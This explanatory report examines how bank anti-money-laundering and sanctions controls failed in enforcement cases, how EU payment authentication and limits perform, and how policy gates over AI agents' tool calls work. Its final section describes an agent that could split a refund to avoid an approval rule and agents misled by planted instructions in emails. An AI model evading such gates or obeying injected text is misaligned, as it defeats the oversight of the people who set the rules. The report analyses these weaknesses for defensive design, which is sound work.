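When a regulator penalises a bank, it usually publishes an account of how the bank's monitoring failed. Banks otherwise keep these details confidential, so the accounts are the fullest public evidence of how rule engines fail in use. In most of the large cases since 2018, launderers did not have to evade the rules because the monitoring had other faults. Some payments never reached the monitoring system, and others reached it with the wrong label. Some banks limited alerts to the number their staff could review, or generated alerts and did not investigate them.

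### Payments that no rule covered

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering and failing to keep an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) puts the settlement at about $3 billion.

According to the US Justice Department, TD did not monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and many domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the US network that carries payroll and bill payments. From at least 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new monitoring scenarios and made no material changes to existing ones.

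The $18.3 trillion is the total value of the transactions the bank didn't monitor. Most of it was surely lawful, since people use these channels for wages and rent, so the figure doesn't show how much laundering the bank missed.

TD knew about the gaps and left them open to save money. Senior executives expected the compliance budget to stay flat even as the bank's profits and risks grew. A new scenario takes little work to write, but people have to review the alerts it produces. Under a fixed budget, a compliance manager who closes a gap in coverage creates a backlog somewhere else.

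Better coverage alone would not have stopped the worst of the laundering. The Justice Department described three networks that moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. The largest deposited much of its money over the counter in cash, the channel that banks watch most closely, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Branch staff noticed the deposits, and some wrote to each other that the customer was laundering money.

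The OCC reached similar conclusions in its own order, whose findings TD neither admitted nor denied. It found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in the bank's monitoring. It also found that since at least 2020 the bank had processed hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions with clear signs of highly suspicious activity, and had repeatedly failed to act on them in time. So besides leaving most payments unmonitored, TD did too little about some of the payments it did monitor.

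### Alerts cut to fit the staff

A bank can run its rules over every payment and still miss a lot of suspicious activity if it raises the thresholds until its analysts can handle the number of alerts. US Bancorp, which owns US Bank, paid $613 million to several US agencies in February 2018, largely for doing this. The Justice Department found that from 2009 to 2014 the bank had capped its alerts according to staffing rather than risk.

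The bank had measured what it was missing because of the cap by running below-the-line tests, in which staff reviewed samples of transactions that fell just short of the thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that between 30% and 80% of the transactions they had sampled over the past year led to a SAR. Redhead estimates that 2% to 10% of ordinary alerts lead to a report. The transactions US Bank was ignoring were therefore several times more likely to be reportable than those analysts at other banks were reviewing.

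The bank's thresholds made sense under Deloitte's rule for setting them only if missing a suspicious transaction cost less than $140, given a share of 30% and the earlier rough estimate of $42 per alert. The bank stopped the tests instead of lowering the thresholds, and it hid the practice from its supervisor, the OCC.

When US Bank later removed the caps and reviewed six months of earlier transactions, it generated more than 24,000 extra alerts and over 2,100 SARs. The conversion rate, about 9%, was well below the rate in the tests, probably because the review covered a much wider range of transactions than the narrow bands just under the thresholds that the tests had covered. It is still near the top of Redhead's range.

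In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for his part in the failures. Subordinates had warned him in memos that the compliance staff were badly overstretched. Regulators seldom fine individual managers, and the memos probably made it possible here.

The Dutch bank ING settled a similar case in September 2018 for €775 million. Dutch prosecutors found that between 2010 and 2016 the bank had configured its monitoring system to generate only a limited number of money-laundering signals, and that its compliance department was understaffed and undertrained. ING had also put customers in the wrong groups, so a scenario could compare a business with the wrong peers. One customer it missed, a trader in women's underwear, laundered about €150 million through its accounts.

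A cap on alerts is hard to tell from a well-tuned threshold, because both reduce alerts and raise the share of analysts' time spent on the strongest cases. An examiner can distinguish them only by asking why the bank chose the number and what it found when it tested activity below the threshold. This is why US Bank's decision to end its tests of that activity mattered so much.

### A missing code and a wrong label

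Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed at a task that needs no judgement. Australian law requires banks to report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days. In 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted and credited cash deposits immediately, so customers could transfer the money within minutes. That November it began labelling some of these deposits with a new transaction code that its reporting program did not check for. By the time the bank found the mistake in 2015, it had failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering about A$625 million.

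The amount in the rule, at least A$10,000, was correct throughout, but the rule's list of transaction codes lacked the new one. A functional test like those the Hong Kong Monetary Authority ran would have exposed the error, as would a simpler check comparing the number of large deposits at the machines with the number of reports.

Besides the coding error, AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that brought the case, found that the bank had introduced the machines without first assessing how launderers might use them. The bank's ordinary transaction monitoring, a separate system, did not work as intended on 778,370 accounts for some or all of a three-year period. The bank also filed many suspicion reports late or not at all. In June 2018 the Federal Court approved a penalty of A$700 million.

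Monitoring failed at the British bank NatWest because the system recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which banks treat as less risky. A rule that counts cash cannot detect cash recorded as something else, however low its threshold. NatWest expected one customer, the Bradford gold dealer Fowler Oldfield, to turn over about £15 million a year and not to deposit cash. Over roughly five years, the firm deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash, and at the peak it brought in up to £1.8 million a day.

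The bank's own investigators failed to act adequately on reports from employees, and the software's mistake does not explain that failure. Couriers carried the cash into branches in bin liners, and employees reported that it smelled musty and that large numbers of Scottish notes were turning up across England. NatWest pleaded guilty to criminal charges brought by the Financial Conduct Authority, and a court fined it £264.8 million in December 2021.

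Errors like these can last for years because analysts complain about pointless alerts but don't notice missing ones. A missing data feed can even look like success, since the workload falls and no one files late reports on transactions they haven't seen. Starling Bank's sanctions filter had a comparable fault, checking customers against only part of the official list.

### Alerts that nobody investigated

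In the cases above, the bank's system produced too few alerts. Bank of America's system produced alerts, but further thresholds determined which ones investigators took up as cases. In a December 2024 order, the OCC found a "systemic failure" to set these thresholds appropriately, along with too few resources for investigating cases. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In the earlier example of the customer who split $37,700 between two accounts, the cash-deposit rule creates an alert on the tenth day. If the bank opens a case only when a customer has, say, three alerts or a high enough score, no one examines that alert. The rule has still worked correctly, and a test of the rule alone would pass.

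The OCC's order instead required the bank to document how it sets its rules and thresholds, test them regularly, and have someone independent confirm that the system captures every account and transaction it is supposed to cover. The bank also had to identify the activity its software does not examine and review it by hand. For each decision not to file a SAR, it had to write down the key facts. No general rule requires such records, so the OCC was asking more than usual of a bank it had lost confidence in.

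The penalties followed on 13 October 2026, when the OCC fined the bank $750 million, the largest penalty in its history. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement, reports that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. This led to large numbers of late SARs, many on activity with signs of money laundering. The bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators.

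FinCEN found that Bank of America had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. More than $1 billion of this involved matters that the government treats as priorities, such as Chinese money laundering networks. FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty, which includes the OCC's $750 million. With a separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement, the total that the U.S. Treasury announced was just over $1.21 billion. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) gives a higher figure in its headline because it counts the $750 million twice.

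The head of the OCC said that the bank processes hundreds of trillions of dollars a year, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, a report for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire. Even at $200 trillion a year, the $5 billion is about one of every 300,000 dollars the bank processed over the seven and a half years that FinCEN examined. The trillions that the bank did not properly monitor would also be a far smaller share of its business than TD's 92%. But "not properly monitored" is a looser description than TD's "unmonitored", and neither agency's published summary gives an exact sum or a percentage.

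The bank has admitted FinCEN's findings, unlike the OCC's from 2024. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers January 2018 to July 2025 and describes the violations as willful. In this kind of civil case, willfulness requires only reckless disregard or willful blindness. The government did not have to show that anyone at the bank knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive, and the bank admitted to willfulness only in this sense.

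Akiva reports that Treasury investigators also found that the bank had relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other financial institutions to identify suspicious activity. A bank that relies mainly on such referrals learns of a launderer only after someone else has noticed. If every bank relied on the others in this way, none of them would produce the warnings.

*BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, an article from the legal news service Law360, reported that compliance officers saw a danger in monitoring systems that lack proper oversight and investigators with real authority. The 2024 order supports this reading, since it criticised both the system's settings and the shortage of staff to support it. Lowering the threshold for opening cases would have helped little without more investigators to work on them.

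The sanctions settlement is one example of how such faults combine in a system meant to stop payments. It covered 475 apparent violations. The bank had sent payments through blocked banks because of technical and human error, had been slow to add newly sanctioned names to its watchlists, and had calibrated its alerts so poorly that some sanctioned people could make payments and withdraw money. The Treasury's sanctions office considered the violations non-egregious, which helps explain why this part of the penalty was so small.

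### Repairs that did not happen

A public order does not guarantee that a bank will fix the problem. The OCC issued its 2024 order against Bank of America about two months after TD's $3 billion settlement, which had given every large American bank a fresh reason to take its monitoring seriously. More than a year later, Bank of America was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity and had completed few of the significant steps the order required. A gap in its monitoring had also let through potential trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise a transfer of money as payment for goods, for instance by overstating the price.

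Bank of America told CNBC that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs. This does not necessarily contradict the OCC, because a bank can spend heavily on new systems for years before any of them is ready, while the old thresholds stay in force.

FinCEN penalised the brokerage UBS Financial Services in 2018, when it had too few compliance staff and a backlog of cases, and the firm agreed to improve its monitoring of foreign-currency transactions. In 2026 FinCEN fined it $125 million because it had not made the promised changes, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. Another law firm, Troutman, notes that UBS began the changes only when FinCEN was already investigating. UBS admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act.

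The OCC fined American Express $350 million in October 2026 for deficiencies in its compliance programme, late SARs and inadequate customer checks. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) gives no further detail. The case is evidence that large failures continue, but its cause is unclear because the late reports could have come from missing data, high thresholds or a shortage of investigators.

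Repairs are slow partly because the parts of a monitoring system depend on each other. A bank that adds a missing payment channel gets more alerts. It must hire and train analysts before it can use those alerts, and until then it is tempted to raise a threshold to reduce them. A bank that hires the analysts first pays them while they wait for data that its engineers have not yet connected. An outside deadline makes the delay more expensive but does not remove this problem.

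### How often was the rule itself at fault?

Nine of the cases in the record so far, not counting American Express, have a published cause. They include HSBC, whose scenarios were outdated, and the American bank Community Federal, whose triage software closed too many alerts. The table separates errors in a written condition from failures by the people responsible for it.

| Bank | What went wrong | Was a written condition wrong? | What the bank neglected |
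|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Most payments not covered | Yes, scenarios unchanged for years | Known gaps, to save money |
| US Bancorp | Alerts capped | Yes, thresholds set by staffing | Its own test results |
| ING | Alerts capped | Yes, system set to produce few signals | Staffing and training |
| Commonwealth Bank | Cash reports not filed | Yes, one transaction code missing | Checks on new machines and their data |
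| NatWest | Cash recorded as cheques | No, the data were wrong | Warnings from its own staff |
| Bank of America | Alerts not investigated | Yes, threshold for opening a case | A fault it had known about for years |
| UBS Financial Services | Foreign-currency payments poorly monitored | Unclear | A repair it had promised |
| HSBC | Risks and data missing | Yes, some thresholds almost impossible to reach | Testing and outside advice |
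| Community Federal | Alerts wrongly closed | Yes, flawed triage logic | Thresholds as the business grew |

A written condition was wrong in seven of the nine cases, so bad management alone does not explain those failures. But the organisation failed in all nine, and in most of them its own staff, its advisers or its regulator had warned it before the failure became public.

The effect of correcting a rule's condition would also have varied by bank. At Commonwealth Bank, an engineer could have repaired the cash reporting by adding one code. At US Bancorp, lower thresholds would have sent thousands of alerts to analysts who had no time for them, so the bank needed more staff as much as it needed better thresholds. HSBC's case comes closest to a failure of rule design, because some of its scenarios had little chance of finding anything, whoever reviewed the alerts. But the bank had also never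 tested whether those scenarios worked.

The number of faulty conditions depends on how one classifies a threshold that a manager set to match the number of analysts. Such a threshold is both a bad rule and a bad decision, because a threshold is part of a rule. Treating it only as a bad decision would make US Bancorp and ING purely organisational cases and leave only five faulty conditions.

None of the nine regulators' main findings concerns a launderer who studied a sound, well-maintained rule and stayed just outside it. This is surprising, given how readily people keep their cash below a public threshold. Such evasion may seldom matter much in practice, or regulators may be unlikely to find it, or to punish a bank for it when they do.

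### Why clever evasion is missing from the record

Neglect leaves evidence that investigators can find. At US Bancorp, they could read the test results and the memos about staffing, and at Commonwealth Bank, they could count the reports that the bank should have filed. But when a launderer keeps every payment within the normal range for that kind of customer, the bank has no alert to mishandle or warning to ignore, so the examiner finds nothing wrong in the file.

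The law also skews enforcement cases toward organisational failures. US banks have a duty to run a reasonably designed programme, not to catch every criminal, so a bank that ran good rules, tested them and was fooled anyway has probably broken no law. FinCEN's test for a willful violation adds to the skew, because it covers reckless disregard and willful blindness, which are both failings of people and organisations. It is therefore partly circular to conclude from these cases that organisations were at fault.

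The size of this effect can be worked out for assumed numbers. Let *n* be the true number of serious failures caused by neglect and *e* the number caused by clever evasion, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that a regulator detects and proves each kind. On average, the public record will then contain them in the ratio

neglect / evasion = (*n* / *e*) × (*p* / *q*)

Suppose neglect and evasion cause equally many failures, but regulators can prove 30% of the failures caused by neglect and only 1% of those caused by evasion. The record will then contain about 30 cases of neglect for each case of evasion, and nine cases drawn from it at random would have about a 74% chance of including no evasion. Finding no evasion in nine cases is therefore quite compatible with evasion being as common as neglect.

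The nine cases fit less well with evasion being far more common. With 1,000 failures from evasion instead of 100, a quarter of the record would concern evasion, and the chance that nine randomly drawn cases would include no evasion would fall to about 8%. But this result assumes that regulators can prove 1% of evasion cases. If they could prove only one in a thousand, the record would again contain 30 cases of neglect for each case of evasion. The nine are also the best-known and largest penalties rather than a random sample, and large penalties go to banks that behaved badly.

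Some of the cases came to light through investigations of criminals rather than through a bank's paperwork, which removes part of the bias. Police investigated the people behind Fowler Oldfield, and prosecutors pursued the network that brought cash to TD. Both groups operated crudely, carrying huge sums over the counter in full view of staff. But police also catch careless criminals more easily than careful ones.

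Crude methods may also have been enough. A launderer whose bank accepts cash in bin liners gains nothing from studying its thresholds, and a gift card for an employee is cheaper than a network of helpers making small deposits. The enforcement record therefore mostly shows how monitoring performs against people who had little need to adapt. If banks repaired the faults in the table, some launderers would give up or move elsewhere, but others would have reason to work harder at evasion, and the weaknesses of the rules themselves would matter more.

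There is little evidence from outside enforcement actions. The Spar Nord study found no sign of customers staying just below the bank's secret thresholds, but it could not have detected those who stayed well below them.

A regulator could learn more by starting with convicted launderers and checking whether their banks' rules had flagged the payments. If the rules had produced alerts that nobody followed up, the fault would lie with the organisation. If fully working rules had produced no alerts, the launderers had either evaded them or used a method the rules did not cover. Such a study would still omit launderers who were never caught, but it would include banks that regulators had not found at fault.

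The searches that regulators order after a penalty can find only some of the suspicious transactions that monitoring missed. FinCEN requires Bank of America to work with a third party to find and report suspicious transactions that went undetected, and the total may well rise above $5 billion. These searches usually apply corrected rules and thresholds to old payments. They can find what the bank should have caught with those rules, but they will again miss a customer whose payments stayed within the corrected limits.

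## Do rules that block payments work better than rules that flag them?

Blocking works better than flagging when the rule can check what matters before the money moves and honest customers can pass the check easily. Europe's customer authentication rules come closest to meeting both conditions, and they have worked well against thieves with stolen card details. Sanctions filters, which search payment messages for forbidden names, have a weaker record because they can check only what someone else has written in the message. Fixed limits on amounts cap the loss from a single theft, but there is little evidence of their effect on total losses.

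### How a sanctions filter matches names

Sanctions forbid banks from serving certain people, companies and countries. Governments publish lists of names, and a bank checks its customers and the parties to each payment against them. If a name matches, the bank holds the payment until someone reviews it.

An exact comparison would miss every misspelling, so filters calculate how similar two names are and stop anything above a threshold. The simplest measure, edit distance, counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested such measures on pairs of names like these:

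| Name in the payment | Same company as the listed "NPC International"? | Characters to change, out of 17 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVC International | No | 1 | 94% |
| N.P.C. Int'l (punctuation ignored) | Yes | 9 | 47% |

With a threshold of 85%, the filter would stop the unrelated NVC International and let the sanctioned company through. The bank can fix the second mistake by expanding common abbreviations before it compares the names. The first is harder to fix, because a threshold of 95% would let NVC International through but would also let the sanctioned company through whenever a clerk mistyped one letter of its name.

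On these pairs, language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true ones. But they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the conventional methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest sending only the doubtful cases to a language model, which cut the time by 45% without reducing accuracy. They used another language model to help write the test names and included far more near matches than a bank would see in ordinary payments, so the percentages may not hold in a live system.

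People can also get past a filter without trying. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested a conventional filter on 12,200 invented customers, some of them based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. The filter found all the listed people whose names were spelled as on the list, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

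The same filter stopped about 135 innocent customers for every 1,000 it screened. A real bank would stop fewer, because Huyut deliberately included many people who shared a name with someone on the list. Checking dates of birth reduced the number to 24. A rule that required an exact date match cleared about half of the listed people the filter had caught, because Huyut had given half of them small date errors, such as a swapped day and month. A rule that allowed for such errors cleared none of them, once Huyut had excluded 21 customers whose dates were wrong because of a programming mistake.

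Three language models given the same policy held up between 1 and 17 innocent customers per 1,000, fewer than the date rule did, but they cleared around 2% of the listed people. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only behind a fixed date check and should refer every doubtful name to a person.

### Starling Bank's partial list

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that from July 2017 to January 2023, the British online bank Starling screened its customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list. A configuration error had limited the filter to listed people with British citizenship or residence.

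In the last seven months of that period, the filter produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers. Nobody noticed, because Starling did not track the number of alerts and had no procedure for testing the filter. After correcting the error, the bank rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts, roughly one for every 73. It found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

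Starling had also been screening payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and had not screened all of its international payments. When it checked almost 4 million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. The FCA says only that the search found "a number of potential" breaches. A search of old records can be broader than a live filter, and one payment can raise several alerts. But a bank that ran a live filter with those settings might have to hold up a large share of its customers' international payments.

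A second block at Starling failed too. In September 2021 the bank agreed with the FCA to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls. It then opened 54,359 such accounts. An outside consultancy found that senior managers had not told the engineers responsible for changing the bank's systems about the ban. Breaches fell sharply after Starling introduced daily automated checks in 2023, but the bank did not report a month without one until April 2024. The FCA fined Starling £29 million for both failures.

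Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) reports that some firms had tested their filters so little that the filters could not find even exact matches with the British sanctions list.

### Names removed from payment messages

BNP Paribas, a French bank, got payments past American sanctions filters by removing the names that would have triggered them. A dollar payment between two foreign parties usually passes through a US bank, which has to screen it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, describes BNP's methods in its *Settlement Agreement* with the bank. Staff left the names of sanctioned parties out of the messages they sent to American banks, or replaced them with BNP's own name or a code word.

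The bank's Geneva subsidiary also used a method in two steps for customers in Sudan:

1. It moved dollars on its own books from a Sudanese bank's account to the account of a bank in a third country.
2. It sent the dollars through the United States in the name of the third-country bank, without mentioning Sudan.

An American bank saw only the second step. The message contained no sanctioned name, so better name matching would not have helped.

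A sender can also learn from a block what to change. In 2006 some of BNP's Cuban payments were blocked when they reached the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas pleads guilty*, the bank removed the references to Cuba from those payments and resubmitted them as a lump sum.

Even when a bank stopped a suspicious payment, it still depended on an honest answer to its questions about the customer. In January 2012 an American bank held a $500,000 payment from a company in Dubai and asked BNP whether the company had links to Iran. BNP passed the question to the company, which said it had none. A compliance officer in Paris approved that reply without checking the company's file, which contained a handwritten note reading "Iranian ownership". BNP sent another 64 payments for the company through the United States that year, worth more than $292 million.

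OFAC counted 3,897 apparent violations by BNP between 2005 and 2012, involving about $10.2 billion. BNP settled them for $963.6 million as part of a wider settlement with several authorities, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for June 30, 2014* (2014).

BNP was unusually well placed to evade filters, because American banks relied on it to describe its own customers. The case is weaker evidence about people who have to deceive their own bank first. But any filter that relies on the sender's description has the same weakness, as would a gate that relied on an AI agent's account of its own tool call. BNP later upgraded its filter to look for messages from which someone might have removed a name. It added this proxy rule because removing the name so easily defeated the direct rule.

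### Customer authentication in Europe

Authentication rules check something that is harder for the payer to fake. EU law has required "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments since 2020. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the resulting code works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 book order can't use it to send €4,000 to another account.

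Banks may skip the check for some payments, including small or regular ones and those that an automated analysis rates as low-risk. If they do, they are liable for any payment the customer did not authorise.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In 2024, the fraudulent share of card payments within the area, by value, was twice as high when the customer had not authenticated the payment. The true effect of authentication may be larger, because banks mostly skip the check when they consider a payment safe.

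Among card payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, the fraud rate was about three times as high without authentication as with it. This is probably a fairer measure of what the check contributes than the comparison with domestic payments, which had a fraud rate 17 times lower. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because even authenticated payments leaving the area had unusually high fraud rates, so something else makes such payments riskier.

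For credit transfers, in which customers send money directly from their bank accounts, authenticated transfers instead have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The check is unlikely to be the cause, because the transfers that banks exempt from it are often between a customer's own accounts or within secure company systems, where thieves have few opportunities.

The EBA and ECB also suggest that thieves aim at payments likely to be exempt, but the fraud rates are only weak evidence of this. In 2024 about 0.10% of the value of small online card payments made under an exemption was fraudulent, only slightly more than the 0.091% for online card payments of every kind. The rate for card payments in general was much lower, at 0.033%, but most of those take place in shops, where fraud is rare.

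### Customers who approve the fraud themselves

Authentication confirms that the right customer is making the payment, but it can't show whether a criminal has talked the customer into it, for instance by posing as the bank's security staff. Such a payment passes the check because the customer willingly enters the authentication code.

This kind of deception made up 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud rose by 24% over the same year, to €2.5 billion. From these figures one can work out roughly how each part changed:

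| Fraudulent credit transfers | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal deceived the customer | €1.31 billion | €1.85 billion | +41% |
| All other methods | €0.71 billion | €0.65 billion | −8% |

Deception therefore accounts for the whole increase. The figures fit the idea that authentication pushed criminals towards deceiving customers. When announcing the report, the EBA (2025) said that authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, while new kinds are growing. The figures can't prove that criminals switched, since nobody tracks individual criminals across methods, and deception might have grown anyway as more people moved their social lives and banking online.

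Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB think one reason may be that some banks treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised, and so refuse a refund.

More recent figures from Ireland also show fraud rising after years of enforced authentication. Fraudulent payments there rose by more than a quarter in 2025 (The Irish Times, *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026). More than 10% of people said they had been a victim of fraud that year, up from 3.9% in 2019, before the authentication rules took effect (The Irish Times, *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says*, 2026), though those victims include people who lost money in ways no payment rule covers.

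Since October 2025 most banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a transfer goes out. If the names differ, the bank warns the customer, who can still go ahead. The warning should help when a criminal claims to be the tax office but uses a private person's account, unless the criminal has already given the victim an excuse for the mismatch. The European figures end in 2024, too early to show any effect.

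### Limits on amounts

Europe's rules limit contactless card payments directly, much like a cap on cash withdrawals. A customer can tap a card without a PIN for up to €50 at a time, and the bank must ask for authentication again after either about €150 in total or five payments. A thief can therefore take at most about €250 by tapping a stolen card.

Fraud on these contactless payments is very low, at or below 0.01% of their value. The limit is probably only part of the reason, because a thief also needs the physical card, and owners tend to notice when it is gone.

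Low limits per payment don't guarantee low total losses, because thieves can steal card details by the thousand and make many small payments. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, but there were about 17 million of them, worth €1.3 billion. Fraudulent credit transfers averaged €2,155, and about 1.2 million of them came to €2.5 billion. The EBA and ECB note that cards often have lower spending limits than transfers, which may partly explain why the average fraudulent card payment was smaller.

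The main benefit of a daily limit on transfers may be delay. Without a limit, a criminal who has persuaded someone to send €10,000 could get it in one afternoon. With a limit of €2,000 a day, the victim has to keep believing the story for five days, and a relative or the bank has time to step in. The limit would also delay legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat.

This reasoning is plausible but largely untested. The European figures do not isolate the effect of any single limit, and they omit the honest payments that banks refused or customers gave up on. A proper evaluation would compare banks that lowered a limit with similar banks that had not yet done so. It would also have to count losses through every channel, because launderers' responses to reporting thresholds suggest that some crime would move to other channels.

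### What a false stop costs

Without such evaluations, one can at least calculate how accurate a blocking rule needs to be. Blocking saves more than it costs if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent, *L* is the average loss prevented and *c* is the average cost of stopping an honest payment, including the customer's trouble.

Suppose a bank blocked payments using a rule as inaccurate as many monitoring rules, so that 95% of the payments it stopped were legitimate. It would stop 19 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. The average fraudulent transfer is €2,155, so blocking transfers would be worthwhile if each false stop cost less than about €113. The average fraudulent card payment is €76, so the limit for cards would be €4. A shopper turned away at the till with a full trolley would probably put the cost above €4. Both limits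 are generous, because the calculation leaves out criminals who try again after being stopped.

Authentication avoids most of this problem by making *c* very small. An honest customer who is stopped can lift the block in a few seconds with a phone, while a thief without the phone usually can't. Banks can therefore apply the check even when almost all the payments are legitimate. A customer who is stopped for sharing a name with someone on a sanctions list can't lift the block and has to wait for an analyst. Banks accept these false stops because they have no legal alternative.

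Flagging a payment after it goes through avoids delaying honest customers, but it recovers little money. If the money has already left the country, even a correct alert the next day is mostly useful to the police. Payment firms reported €2.5 billion of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 and €2.2 billion of losses, which suggests that victims and banks recovered only about 12% of the money. This estimate is rough because firms may record a loss in a later year than the fraud.

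Flagging has the advantage of secrecy. If the Americans had let BNP's Cuban payments through and quietly recorded them, the bank would have had less reason to change its messages, and investigators could have kept reading the names. But the money would have reached the sanctioned parties, which the law was meant to prevent.

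## How do policy gates over AI actions work, and what can they guarantee?

A policy gate, like a bank's blocking rule, enforces only the conditions written into it. It is hard to write conditions that match what people want, and some requirements cannot be written as such conditions.

### The decision as a function

Jin and colleagues define a gate's decision as a function of four things:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

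The arguments are the details of the call, such as an amount and an account number. The state is whatever the gate can look up at that moment, such as a database record or the list of earlier calls. The policy is the set of rules. "Ask" means referring the call to a person.

Each rule has an outcome that applies only if the call meets three tests: one on the tool's name, one on the arguments and one on the state. For example, a rule might deny any use of the file-deletion tool on the folder "accounts" while an audit is open.

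If several rules apply to the same call, their order matters. Jin and colleagues' gate first blocks anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions and, in read-only mode, anything that would change data. It then checks bans specific to the current task, then the operator's general rules, and then the defaults for the agent's permission mode, so a broad permission cannot override a ban for the task. If no rule matches, the gate allows the call unless the tool's settings require a person to confirm it, so a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for may go through.

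### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a shop's AI agent can pay refunds with a tool that takes an order, an amount and an account. The shop puts a gate with three rules in front of the tool:

```
Limit rule:     DENY  if the amount plus earlier refunds on the
                      order is more than the customer paid
Account rule:   DENY  if the account is not the one that paid
Approval rule:  ASK   if the amount is more than $200
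Otherwise:      ALLOW
```

A customer who paid $260 by card for a coat writes that it arrived torn and asks for a refund to a new bank account. The table lists the agent's calls, including a later one for another order.

| Call | Already refunded | Limit rule | Account rule | Approval rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $260 to the new account | $0 | Passes | Fails | Not reached | Deny |
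| $260 to the card | $0 | Passes | Passes | Applies | Ask |
| $260 to the card again | $260 | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | Deny |
| $40 to the card for a scarf | $0 | Passes | Passes | Does not apply | Allow |

The gate refuses the call to send the refund to the new account and returns the reason, so the agent proposes refunding the card instead. An employee approves that refund. The payment service then responds slowly, and the agent wrongly concludes that the refund failed and tries to send it again. The limit rule stops the duplicate, but only if the shop records each refund as soon as it goes out. If the records update overnight, the duplicate would reach the employee, who might approve it.

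No rule checks whether the coat was torn, because the shop's records don't contain that fact. A customer who lies about a $150 coat gets the money immediately. The account rule also blocks refunds to honest customers who have closed the account they paid from. The agent could avoid the approval rule by paying the $260 in two parts, since only the limit rule adds up refunds.

The gate's decisions also depend on where its facts come from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements. If a hostile email persuades the agent that the account holder has approved a transfer, that belief does not affect the gate's decision. The sanctions filters that BNP Paribas evaded lacked this protection.

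### Where the rules come from

Developers can write the rules by hand. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), AgentSpec gives them a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action to enforce. A language model can also draft such rules. Yu and colleagues cite AgentSpec's results, in which model-drafted rules for embodied agents, such as robots, had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. These rules were seldom wrong when they fired, but they missed almost three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

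Progent, another system, restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Developers can write its rules, or a language model can generate new ones for each user request. Yu and colleagues tested the generated rules on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. The rules cut the attacker's success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two user requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so the generated rules couldn't specify it.

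NOMOS instead derives its rules from an organisation's written policy, once, before the agent starts work. A language model matches each sentence of the policy to conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work.

Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for a simulated airline and 7 of 53 for a simulated retailer. One retail draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started. In a separate test without the code checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules were unusable. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

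A rule can also be well formed and do the opposite of what the policy requires. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations through the rule. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests made in successful conversations. Like banks' replays of old transactions, this method can test a rule only on situations that have already occurred.

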